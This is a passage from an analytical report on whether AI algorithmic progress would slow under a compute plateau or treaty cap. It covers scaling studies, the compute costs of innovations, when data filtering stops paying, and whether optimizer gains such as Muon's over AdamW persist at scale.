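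The experiments were also very small. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the study drew conclusions about 10^23 FLOP from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs. Scale-dependence might itself change over that range. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better hyperparameters could narrow the gap. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning how to scale Transformers.

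Pretraining loss, the loss from a model's main training on a large body of text, misses much of the recent improvement in models. Epoch AI guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, and attributes much of this to better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model about a million times more efficient. Their architectural differences hardly seem enough to explain a gain that large. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the likelier cause.

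One way to get better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. This saving doesn't obviously require compute to grow, but someone has to train the teacher first. If the largest training run were capped, distillation could still provide existing capabilities with much less compute. Epoch AI cautions that distillation doesn't take a lab beyond the capabilities it has already reached.

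It is harder to tell how much the gain from reinforcement learning, which most recent reasoning models rely on, depends on compute. A model tries problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A very weak model hardly ever succeeds, so training has little to strengthen. For that reason, Forethought thinks it rather likely that the gain depends strongly on scale. But no study has measured how the gain varies with compute, and doing so would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes after many other choices about data and training.

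### Which advances need large amounts of compute?

Sanderson and colleagues asked whether language models would keep improving if compute were frozen. They classified each of seven advances as compute-dependent if its main benefit appears in large runs, or compute-independent if its benefit is similar at all scales. They took most of their figures for the gains from the papers that introduced the methods.

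| Advance | What it does | Estimated gain in compute | Compute-dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all the words of a text at once | 20–50 | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | Runs only part of the network on each token | 7–11 | Yes |
| Sparse attention | Compares each word with only some earlier ones | 4.8–7 | Yes |
| Multi-query attention | Stores less information while generating text | About 1 in training, though text generation can be 12 times faster | Yes |
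| Rotary position embeddings | Encode word order as rotations | 1.7 | No |
| Layer normalization | Rescales internal numbers for each input | 1.67 | No |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data within the chip | About 1, though training is 2–4 times faster | No |

The paper concludes that progress could continue if compute stopped growing now, but that the largest advances have tended to depend on compute. Hardware controls alone would therefore slow progress but not end it.

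The line between compute-dependent and compute-independent methods is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Sanderson and colleagues class multi-query attention as compute-dependent partly because its memory savings matter more in large models. In their tests, its training gain was 0.673 on the smaller model and 0.931 on the larger, both below the break-even value of 1, so it didn't help at either size. The bundle of three compute-independent changes described earlier lost almost half its gain on the larger model, whereas Gundlach's exponents show no such decline for changes of this kind. The two studies used different baselines and training lengths, and both trained only small models.

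DeepSeek-V3 is the main real-world example of progress with limited compute, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. Its developers trained it in 2.788 million GPU-hours, while the comparable Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on more powerful chips. However, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* observes that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most were compute-dependent and work best at scale. DeepSeek had less compute than its rivals, but still enough for those methods to work well.

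The level at which compute stops growing therefore also matters. A lab that could still train at the scale of today's largest runs could keep the advantage it now gets from mixture-of-experts models, but under a treaty cap of 10^24 FLOP it would lose whatever part of that advantage appears only in larger runs.

### How much compute did the inventions take?

Discovering and testing an idea also takes compute, possibly much less than the amount that makes the idea valuable. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 pretraining innovations in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he totaled the FLOP of all the experiments in the original paper, where the paper gave enough detail, and estimated the hardware's speed.

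Developing the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs, and FlashAttention took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, often because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still required many chips. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training across chips, needed hardware about as fast as 50 of Nvidia's H100s.

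Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed with limited compute. Such a limit resembles a plateau in total research compute at a low level. Researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations under a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or under a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

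Barnett's conclusion seems to conflict with that of Gundlach and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. Barnett counts every innovation equally, while two advances account for 88 percent of the progress in the Gundlach study. A cap on the largest training run might not stop researchers from inventing the next Transformer, but it could keep anyone from using it at the scale where it helps most.

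Barnett's catalog probably understates the compute that goes into research. It covers only methods that succeeded, so it omits failed experiments, and it often omits the later runs that confirmed a method at scale. But the figures show how much compute researchers used when it was plentiful, and they could probably have managed with less.

Among innovations that took a measurable number of operations, compute per paper grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.86 to 3.38. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. This could mean that good ideas now take more compute to find, or just that researchers use whatever they have. A plateau would probably slow discovery in the first case but might not in the second, and it's unclear from the catalog which is true.

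### Would progress slow down?

The simplest inference is that a compute plateau would slow algorithmic progress, because existing methods would stop gaining value and new ones would have to supply all the improvement. Gundlach and colleagues draw this conclusion. If the future resembled Forethought's counterfactual, efficiency would double about every 13 months instead of every 7. Without another advance like the Transformer, each doubling would take much longer.

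Forethought also describes how the same evidence could make faster progress more likely. Each level of compute might have its own set of methods, which researchers can find only once they can train at that level. The methods they found at 10^18 FLOP would then tell us little, in either direction, about how many remain to be found at 10^27, and there could be far more.

If the largest training runs stopped growing, researchers would have more time to look for methods that work at a given scale. When the largest runs grow 4.1 times a year, a run at the frontier falls to a tenth of the size of the largest in about 20 months. Under a cap, the same scale would stay at the frontier indefinitely, and cheaper chips would let more people experiment at that scale. Researchers might well find methods they would have passed over in the scaling era.

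The record at small scale is a reason not to expect much progress at fixed compute. Universities have been able to afford runs of 10^18 FLOP for years, yet the ablations found few large gains at that scale after the Transformer. But those ablations tested methods that became standard in the field, largely through their use in large models. Labs following scaling-era rules had good reason to drop a trick that worked well at 10^18 FLOP but failed at 10^22, and the ablations would have missed it. Their estimate of progress at fixed compute may therefore be too low.

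Growing compute has also made good ideas easier to recognize. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026. Even a badly built one might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, which would make its advantage obvious. If compute stopped growing, an idea's advantage would stop growing too, so researchers would need more careful measurements or better research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing before seeing results.

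Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned the pessimistic inference into a forecast. They model the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. In simplified form, their argument has two steps:

growth of horizon = b · (growth of compute + growth of algorithms)

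growth of algorithms = k · growth of compute

where b and k are constants. Substituting the second line into the first makes growth of the horizon equal to b(1 + k) times growth of compute. If compute grew half as fast, the horizon would eventually take twice as long to double. If compute stopped growing, the horizon would too.

The second step, which is contested, assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as the compute for experiments grows. Barnett's rising figures are consistent with this, but they don't establish that researchers needed the extra compute. Past data can't settle the question either, because compute grew while algorithms improved. The assumption also excludes the possibility that automated AI researchers could speed up progress with a fixed amount of compute by choosing better experiments or producing better training data. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of training compute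 would probably constrain even automated researchers strongly, but it doesn't rule out that they could overcome it.

The forecast also depends on which kind of plateau occurs. If total research compute stayed flat, the model implies that progress would eventually stop. If a treaty capped only the largest training run, experimental compute could keep growing. The second equation would then need a separate term for experimental compute, and the same reasoning would imply that progress would slow but not stop.

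## When does filtering training data stop paying?

Researchers following scaling-era rules of thumb would distrust data filtering because it helps small models, while large ones may eventually do better without it. Filtering is one of the few such tricks for which someone has tried to locate that crossover at full scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) estimates that filtering all of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, stops helping at around 10^30 FLOP. No lab would reach that point if compute plateaued near today's level.

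### What a filter does

Web archives contain a lot of badly formatted and uninformative text, so a filter decides which documents a model trains on. RefinedWeb, a widely used cleaning procedure, is fairly loose. The version in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* keeps 24 trillion of the raw crawl's 240 trillion tokens.

Stricter filters usually rely on a classifier. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual recipe. Developers take a small set of trusted documents, train a classifier to tell them apart from ordinary web text, score every document in the archive, and keep the top few percent. With a perfect classifier, the score of a document x would be

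s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x))

where each p is the probability of finding x in that collection. A high score therefore goes to text that is common in the trusted set and rare on the web at large. DCLM-Baseline, a filter of this type, keeps roughly 2 percent of the crawl.

Training on a bad token takes as much compute as training on a good one, so filtering lets a lab use its compute on better text. But filtering also leaves less text, which has to be repeated in a long training run.

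### Mohri's experiment

Mohri and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on subsets of Common Crawl ranging from 670 million to 10 billion tokens. They compared the smallest subset, unfiltered, with five filtered versions of it. They varied the number of training steps, in some cases making more than 100 passes over the same text, and tuned the weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that limits overfitting.

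The unfiltered pool gave the worst loss when compute was low and the best loss when compute was highest. This reversal depended heavily on model size. With the smallest model, the unfiltered pool showed no sign of overtaking the data from four of the five filters, however long the model trained.

DCLM-Baseline's strict filter keeps only 2 percent of a 670-million-token pool, or about 13 million tokens. Because having so little data could put the filter at a disadvantage, Mohri and colleagues gave it 100 million tokens instead, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The unfiltered pool still did better once the model was large enough and trained for long enough. Their results on three question-answering benchmarks were much noisier than the losses but showed roughly the same trends.

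They then added junk, including documents with their words in random order. This did little harm to large models. A 330-million-parameter model even had a lower average loss when they mixed in shuffled text equal to twice the size of the pool. The advantage disappeared on the first token of a document, where there is no earlier text to indicate whether the document is shuffled.

False statements should be different, since a model that reads "Copenhagen is the capital of France" often enough will presumably learn it. Mohri and colleagues checked how common such statements are by searching the crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and having an AI model judge whether they supported or contradicted the correct answer. On average, 2 to 6 documents per question supported it and fewer than 0.25 contradicted it. They call the check very brief, and it could easily miss rare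 topics on which most of the web is wrong.

Their explanation for the harmlessness of junk is that a large model has room to handle good and bad text separately. They prove a version of this for a very simple linear network that has to learn several unrelated tasks. If the network has rank r (roughly, the number of separate patterns it can store), its lowest possible error is

σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + σ²_ρ + noise

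where σ_1 to σ_ρ are the strengths of the patterns in the data, strongest first. A small network has to give up the weakest patterns, and junk can crowd out useful ones. Once r reaches ρ, the σ terms vanish and the extra tasks do no harm. But the result concerns the best solution the network could represent. It leaves out the compute that the network uses on junk along the way, which is the main drawback of junk when compute is limited.

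### Where 10^30 comes from

For each model size and pool size, Mohri and colleagues looked for the smallest number of training steps at which the unfiltered pool beats the best loss that RefinedWeb reaches with any amount of training. For a given model, the unfiltered pool therefore overtakes RefinedWeb at equal compute no later than this, and possibly earlier.

The training needed to reach the crossing grows faster than the pool. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over the pool of 670 million tokens, three over the pool of 2 billion, and ten over the pool of 10 billion. A pool 15 times larger required about 150 times as much training. Larger models need fewer passes. A model with 80 million parameters reached the crossing on the smallest pool but not on the largest.

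Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to all 240 trillion tokens under two assumptions about how a lab would divide its compute between model size and training tokens. The first fixes the ratio at 600 training tokens per parameter, which they take from DeepSeek V4. The second fixes the number of passes over the data at four. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so each assumption gives one crossing per model size. Extending a straight line through these crossings on a logarithmic plot gives an estimate for the full crawl, which is near 10^30 FLOP under both assumptions.

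The largest training run the paper cites used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so reaching the crossing at 10^30 FLOP takes about 2,000 times as much compute. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, labs will get there in about 4.7 years, or 4.2 to 5.5 years across Epoch AI's confidence interval for the growth rate. If growth stopped below 10^30 FLOP, they would never get there. A treaty cap of 10^24 FLOP would leave them short by a factor of a million.

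Mohri and colleagues say they expect filtering to remain important when compute is the bottleneck. Someone who remembered only the paper's title and treated it as a rule would make the wrong choice for every training run now possible on the full crawl. This makes the paper a natural source of test questions for AI systems.

Following that rule would take much more compute. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, models trained on the best-scoring tenth of the text needed 4.7 times less compute to reach the same benchmark results as models trained on all of it, at budgets of 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. The reduction was 10.4-fold on one set of science questions but only 1.8-fold on a test of resolving pronouns. At 6 × 10^22 FLOP, filtering still raised average accuracy from 63.3 to 66.5 percent on one data pool and from 64.9 to 67.5 percent on another.

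### How solid is the extrapolation?

The projection extends far beyond the experiments. Each of Mohri's runs used a single eight-chip machine for at most about three days, which allows roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The projected crossing requires about 500 million times more compute, and the full crawl is 24,000 times larger than the biggest pool tested. The fitted lines have R² above 0.99, but each has at most five points, one per model size, and some of the crossings they are fitted to are themselves extrapolated from runs that stopped too early.

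The 1-billion-parameter model crossed on the 10-billion-token pool at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. As a rough estimate, a line from there to 10^30 FLOP at 240 trillion tokens means that the crossing rises with pool size to the power of about 2.1. If that exponent were 10 percent too high or too low, the crossing would move by a factor of about eight, or 1.3 years if compute grew fivefold a year. The exponent would have to be about 36 percent lower to bring the crossing down to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. So the date when filtering stops helping is quite uncertain, but the advice to keep filtering the full crawl if compute plateaus at today's level could hold even if the exponent were fairly far off.

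The two methods describe very different training runs, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10^30 FLOP trains a model of about 17 trillion parameters on 42 passes through the entire crawl. With four passes, the same compute trains a model of about 170 trillion parameters.

Rereading may also be worth much less at that size. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters to measure how much a reread token is worth relative to a fresh one, and found that larger models gained less from rereading. By their estimate, four passes is the right number only for a model of about 3 billion parameters with a Chinchilla-sized amount of text, and larger models should make fewer. The two giant models above are extremely far outside the formula's range, but applying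 it to either one makes unlimited rereading of the crawl equivalent to adding only about 7 percent more fresh text. It's hard to know how this would move the crossing. The filtered text would run out sooner, which favors the unfiltered pool, but the pool would also gain less from its extra passes.

The extrapolation compares the whole crawl with RefinedWeb, which discards about nine-tenths of it. A filter that removed only the worst fifth would leave far more training data and might keep its advantage over the unfiltered crawl well beyond 10^30 FLOP. Showing that the unfiltered crawl eventually beats RefinedWeb therefore doesn't show that it beats every filter.

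Mohri and colleagues list other gaps:

- They trained only dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Mixture-of-experts models may be less stable and need more careful data.
- A small sample of the crawl contains few duplicates, and the full crawl contains many. They doubt that this changes the conclusion, since their models reread everything anyway.
- Synthetic text could extend the filtered set and push the crossing further away. Qin and colleagues' formula gives some reason for doubt here, because it predicts that paraphrases of existing documents stop helping models of 7 billion parameters or more when text is already plentiful.
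- They did no post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

There is some evidence from small models that the advantage of filtered text survives fine-tuning on instructions. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German language models, a 350-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of dense, informative text gave better answers after fine-tuning than a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of randomly sampled text. Training the smaller model took about 30 percent less compute.

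Loss may also be the wrong measure for some filters. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering generally improved scores on a science benchmark but often worsened loss on the documents used as examples of high quality. Mohri's benchmark results are too noisy to show how far the point where filtering stops improving usefulness might be from the point where it stops improving loss.

### Choosing how strictly to filter

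Two years earlier, *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) had found that filtering can help in short training runs but hurt in longer ones, for models that learn to match images with captions. The popular LAION filter kept about a tenth of a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. It raised average accuracy over 18 tasks by 7.5 points when the model saw 128 million samples in training. After about 450 million samples, training on the unfiltered pool gave better accuracy. By then the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair more than 30 times.

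Goyal and colleagues explain this by a loss of value with repetition. In their formula, error falls as a power of the number of samples seen, and the exponent b, which measures how useful the data are, shrinks each time the model sees them again:

b_(k+1) = b · (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here k is the number of earlier viewings and τ is the number of viewings after which the usefulness halves. The best tenth of the pairs started with an exponent of −0.18 and the fourth-best tenth with −0.10. After about four passes, the best tenth was less useful than a first pass over the fourth-best tenth. The best filter therefore loosened gradually as the number of samples grew. For accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the best choice was the top 10 percent of the data up to about 100 million samples, the top 20 percent up to 350 million, and the top 30 percent beyond that.

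The paper argues that filtering cannot ignore compute, but in its experiments the right strictness depends on compute relative to the amount of data. It notes that with ten times as much data, the point where strict filtering becomes worse than looser filtering might come much later. If compute and data both stayed fixed, a lab could find the right strictness once and keep it.

Repetition can't be the whole story, though. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found the same loosening in language models that never reread anything. The best share of text to keep was 3 percent at 10^20 FLOP and 30 percent at 10^23, and the fitted rule is

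share kept (in percent) = 4 × 10^(−5) · C^0.25

At a treaty cap of 10^24 FLOP, the rule puts the best share of data to keep at 40 percent. That share reaches 100 percent at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which the largest runs have already passed and which is about 25,000 times lower than Mohri's crossing. The two results conflict less than this gap suggests, because the rule comes from Nemotron-CC, which its makers had already cleaned and stripped of near-duplicates, and which is almost a third synthetic text. Keeping all of it is very different from keeping all of the raw web. The researchers also warn that a power law may not fit as the share approaches 100 percent, and when they held model size fixed and only lengthened training, the best share rose much more slowly.

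*Introspective X Training* (2026) labels each document with its quality so that the model can learn from weak text without imitating it. Keeping the weaker documents with their labels did better than removing them at every compute level in the study, and the gap widened with compute. If this result holds up, a lab whose compute has stopped growing could use some of the text it would otherwise filter out.

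All of this concerns filtering for quality. Some developers instead filter text to keep a model from learning something, such as a dangerous skill, and the effect of that filtering seems to grow with scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtered models improved more slowly with compute on the unwanted subject than unfiltered models did.

### Short of text or short of compute

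"Use more of the data" is good advice for a lab that is running out of text and bad advice for one that is running out of compute. Qin and colleagues' scaling law makes the difference clear:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η·D′)^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct tokens, and D′ is the number of extra tokens the model gets from repeating or paraphrasing them. The factor η is the value of an extra token relative to a fresh one, between 0 and 1. A lab with spare compute and little text keeps increasing D′ while η falls toward zero. At that point only new text helps, and a mediocre new page helps more than another pass over a good one. If a lab has more text than its compute lets it train on, D′ is zero. A larger pool doesn't help that lab, so it should train once on each of the best pages.

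*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) experimentally separates the effects of data quality and repetition. When good text was scarce, loosening the filter worked better than repeating the top 1 percent. When every quality level was repeated equally, higher-quality data always did better, and as the pools grew, only quality mattered.

The table below shows which shortage a developer of a general-purpose model would face when training on about 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla's rule recommends, or on 600, the ratio used for DeepSeek V4.

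| Training run | Text needed at 20 tokens per parameter | Text needed at 600 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (treaty cap) | 1.8 trillion tokens, 0.8% of the crawl | 10 trillion, 4% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 41 trillion, 17% | 220 trillion, 93% |
| 10^30 FLOP (Mohri's crossing) | 1,800 trillion, about 8 passes | 10,000 trillion, about 42 passes |

Under the cap, a lab following Chinchilla's rule could discard 99 percent of the crawl and still train its model without repeating a page. At the scale of Grok 4, a lab that trains a smaller model on much more text would already have to repeat RefinedWeb about nine times. As compute grows, labs go from being short of compute to being short of text, so advice to filter less makes more sense. If compute stopped growing, that balance would stay the same, or shift slightly back toward a shortage of compute if the web kept growing.

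Some labs would be short of text even then. On the rough line from earlier, the unfiltered pool overtakes RefinedWeb within a cap of 10^24 FLOP if the raw pool holds less than about 300 billion tokens, and within 5 × 10^26 FLOP if it holds less than about 6 trillion. A developer working in a language with little text online could have a pool that small. For them, "always filter" might be the misleading rule, whether or not compute grows.

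## Do clever tricks lose their value at scale?

Many researchers expect small improvements of any kind, not just data filters, to vanish in large models. Optimizers, which adjust a model's parameters, are a good test because several groups have measured the same ones at several sizes. Researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW, the standard optimizer, often claiming they train a model twice as fast.

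After each batch of examples, training produces a gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss. AdamW treats every parameter separately. It keeps a running average of the parameter's gradient and divides it by the gradient's typical size, so that all parameters move at comparable speeds. But most parameters sit in large matrices, and matrix-based optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo update each matrix as a whole. Muon takes the running average M of a matrix's gradient, splits it into

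M = U Σ Vᵀ

and uses U Vᵀ as the update. U and V contain the separate directions in M, and Σ contains their strengths. Dropping Σ makes all the directions equally strong, so a few dominant ones can't crowd out the rest.

### Two benchmarks that disagree

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026; first version September 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They trained models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times as much text as Chinchilla's rule recommends. To tune each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no further change did. For the largest models, they predicted the best settings with a formula fitted to the smaller ones. They defined an optimizer's speedup as the amount of text AdamW would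 need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount that optimizer used.

Many of the twofold speedups claimed over AdamW came from weak baselines. Retuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. No other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The fastest optimizers were all matrix-based, and their speedup fell from 1.4 times for the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon no longer beat AdamW on average benchmark score (67.0 against 67.2).

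However, the speedup grew when a model of a given size trained on more text. Ten times as much compute could therefore raise or lower the speedup, depending on whether a lab uses it for a longer run or a larger model. Wen and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to 16 runs, and these predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of text. Such a run takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so if the prediction is right, Muon would lose its advantage far below even a treaty cap of 10^24 FLOP.

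Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar comparison at about the same time. They trained 2,900 models, using roughly 30,000 GPU-hours, and got a different ranking. At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS did better than the matrix-based methods. AdEMAMix modifies AdamW's running averages, and MARS reduces the noise in its gradients. With a 124-million-parameter model, many optimizers beat AdamW in short runs, but as training lengthened, AdamW narrowed the gap with SOAP and with an improved version of Muon. Wen's group had found that longer training had the opposite effect.

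Wen's group attributes the disagreement largely to batch size. Semenov's group did its most thorough tuning with small batches, whose noisy gradients should favor methods that average out the noise. Batch size can't be the whole explanation, though, because in Semenov's tests MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved with larger ones. Tuning seems a likelier cause. For the larger models, Semenov's group used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models, whereas Wen's group searched more widely and settled on 0.004 to 0.008. Semenov's group also tuned the 124-million-parameter model on 2.1 billion tokens and kept those settings for longer runs. When they retuned for 16.8 billion tokens, SOAP and the improved Muon closed part of their gap with AdEMAMix.

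### Does the gain really shrink?

If a few settings can change how optimizers rank, they might also explain why the speedup shrinks as models grow. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, using models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters with the same widths and depths as Wen's. They tuned each optimizer on the smallest model, then adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for larger models by rules suited to that optimizer. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size. When the researchers left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the advantage quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters.

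A small error can hide a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency. If loss scales as compute to the power of −0.05, that gain lowers the loss by about 1.7 percent, and slightly poor settings can easily raise it by as much.

Wen's group tuned far more carefully than most, but it may still have put Muon at a disadvantage in the largest models. It refitted AdamW's weight decay for each model size but refitted only the learning rate for Muon, because one value of weight decay had seemed good enough in all the smaller Muon runs. Qiu's group found that weight decay should fall as models get wider, and that Muon otherwise loses much of its advantage.

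*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the benchmark, gives a similar explanation, linking the shrinking gains to constant weight decay. Its replacement for weight decay, Hyperball, holds the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was about 10 percent more efficient than AdamW, and Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 percent more efficient. With an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 159 billion tokens, close to the setting in which the earlier scaling law had predicted that Muon would fall behind, Muon with Hyperball finished 0.04 below AdamW in loss. That was a single pair of runs with hand-picked settings, and it doesn't show that ordinary Muon would have done as well.

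The prediction for 7 billion parameters was fragile anyway. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, found that fitting a separate law to each optimizer gives very unstable results. When they left out one run at a time, one of AdamW's coefficients came to 4,966 ± 4,612. Their error in predicting the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell by more than half when they gave all optimizers the same exponents and let each one multiply the effective amount of data by a constant. For Muon, the constant was 1.41 on one family of models and 2.08 on another. This law assumes that the gain is constant, so it can't prove it, but its better predictions are some evidence for the assumption.

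*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) reports separate fits in which three optimizers have nearly the same exponent, about 0.05, and AdamW needs 1.55 times as much compute as Muon. If the exponents are equal, a plateau in compute wouldn't affect the choice of optimizer.

Some larger runs point the same way. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports runs of up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP on mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on a 30-billion-parameter model with the same batch size. The comparison at 72 billion parameters is less controlled, because the Muon run gradually increased its batch size to twice that of the AdamW run. Muon scored higher there on coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on math (80.8 against 84.0).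 The paper doesn't convert these differences into a speedup.

Most of these results don't count the extra time that a matrix-based optimizer takes per step. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon kept its lead over AdamW at an equal number of steps from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters, but AdamW reached intermediate losses sooner in wall-clock time at all four sizes. Better code could reduce Muon's extra time per step. Muon also only approximates U Vᵀ, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) predicts that the usual approximation will fail in some late layers of the largest models unless developers use more rounds of it or better coefficients.

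The evidence favors a fairly steady gain of about 1.4 for well-scaled settings, at least up to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage seems to persist in larger models, but nobody has measured it well enough to rule out a slow decline.

### Three reasons for distrust

Researchers have three different reasons to distrust a clever trick, and a compute plateau would affect each of them differently.

The gain from a trick may shrink as models grow. If the largest training run were capped, any decline beyond the cap would be irrelevant, but a decline below it would matter as much as before. If Muon really fell behind at 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a lab training at 10^24 should still reject it. If its gain only levelled off at 1.1, the lab could keep that gain for as long as the cap lasted.

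The original comparison may have used a badly tuned baseline. In that case the gain was never real, and it won't become real if compute stops growing. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) gives an example from very small models. A variant of Muon that weakens weight decay during training appeared to reduce compute by a factor of 1.52 when both versions used the same settings. After Xin tuned both, the factor was 1.03.

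Xin's results also suggest that a weak baseline can make a trick seem to lose value with scale. As her models grew from 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters, the gap in loss at the shared settings shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte, while the gap between the tuned versions grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051. However, the models are tiny, and the results for the two larger sizes come from one run per setting.

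Finally, complex methods take human labor. Khona's group had to repair SOAP, which became unstable with large batches. They also had to write a new system for distributing the training, because the usual one splits each matrix across many chips and a matrix-based optimizer needs the whole matrix. Tuning adds to the work. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that, in small experiments, the expected shortfall from trying one randomly chosen setting was 13.7 percent for Muon and 7.5 percent for AdamW.

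While compute grows fivefold a year, waiting for more of it is often easier than developing a clever trick. A 1.1-fold efficiency gain is equivalent to about three weeks of compute growth, and a 1.4-fold gain to about two and a half months. If compute stopped growing, developing the trick would take no less labor, but waiting would no longer provide the same gain.

Automated AI researchers might make the labor much cheaper. AI systems could plausibly take over tasks like writing and maintaining a distributed optimizer, so a trick that wasn't worth three months of an engineer's time might become worth adopting. But running those systems would take compute, and if total research compute were flat, that compute would have to come out of the lab's other work.

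Cheap labor also wouldn't replace testing at scale. The flaw in SOAP caused oscillations that died down in a model with 621 million parameters, but at 8 billion parameters it made training diverge. An AI system might have suspected the problem from reading the code, but someone would still have had to train a large model to confirm it.

### When testing becomes the bottleneck

If implementing a trick took almost no labor, a lab would soon have more tricks than it could test. Two runs of the same method end with slightly different losses, because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. Suppose these losses have a standard deviation σ, and a trick lowers the average loss by δ. The number of runs needed with the trick, and again without it, is approximately

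n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 · (σ/δ)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 percent, which means that a useless trick would appear to help or hurt in one test out of 20. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80 percent, the chance of detecting a trick that works.

The lab from the earlier examples has 10^26 FLOP a year, enough for 100 full-size runs at 10^24 FLOP if it does nothing else.

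| Effect of the trick | Runs with the trick | Total runs, with and without | Share of the year's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 16 | 32 | 32% |
| σ/2 | 63 | 126 | 126% |
| σ/4 | 252 | 504 | 504% |

The lab could test three tricks a year if each had an effect as large as σ, but it couldn't finish even one test in a year if the effect were half that size. If the size of the largest run were capped, cheaper chips would allow 370 full-size runs a year after five years. That would be enough to test eleven tricks with the larger effect or nearly three with the smaller one.

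Effects as small as σ occur in practice. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports losses for a 124-million-parameter model of 3.370 ± 0.009 with AdamW, 3.379 ± 0.006 with Shampoo and 3.305 ± 0.009 with SOAP. SOAP's lead is obvious, but if the spreads are standard deviations between runs, telling Shampoo from AdamW reliably would take about 12 runs of each. The gap between those two is worth roughly 5 percent of compute, by the same conversion as before. The noise may be quite different in a run of 10^24 FLOP.

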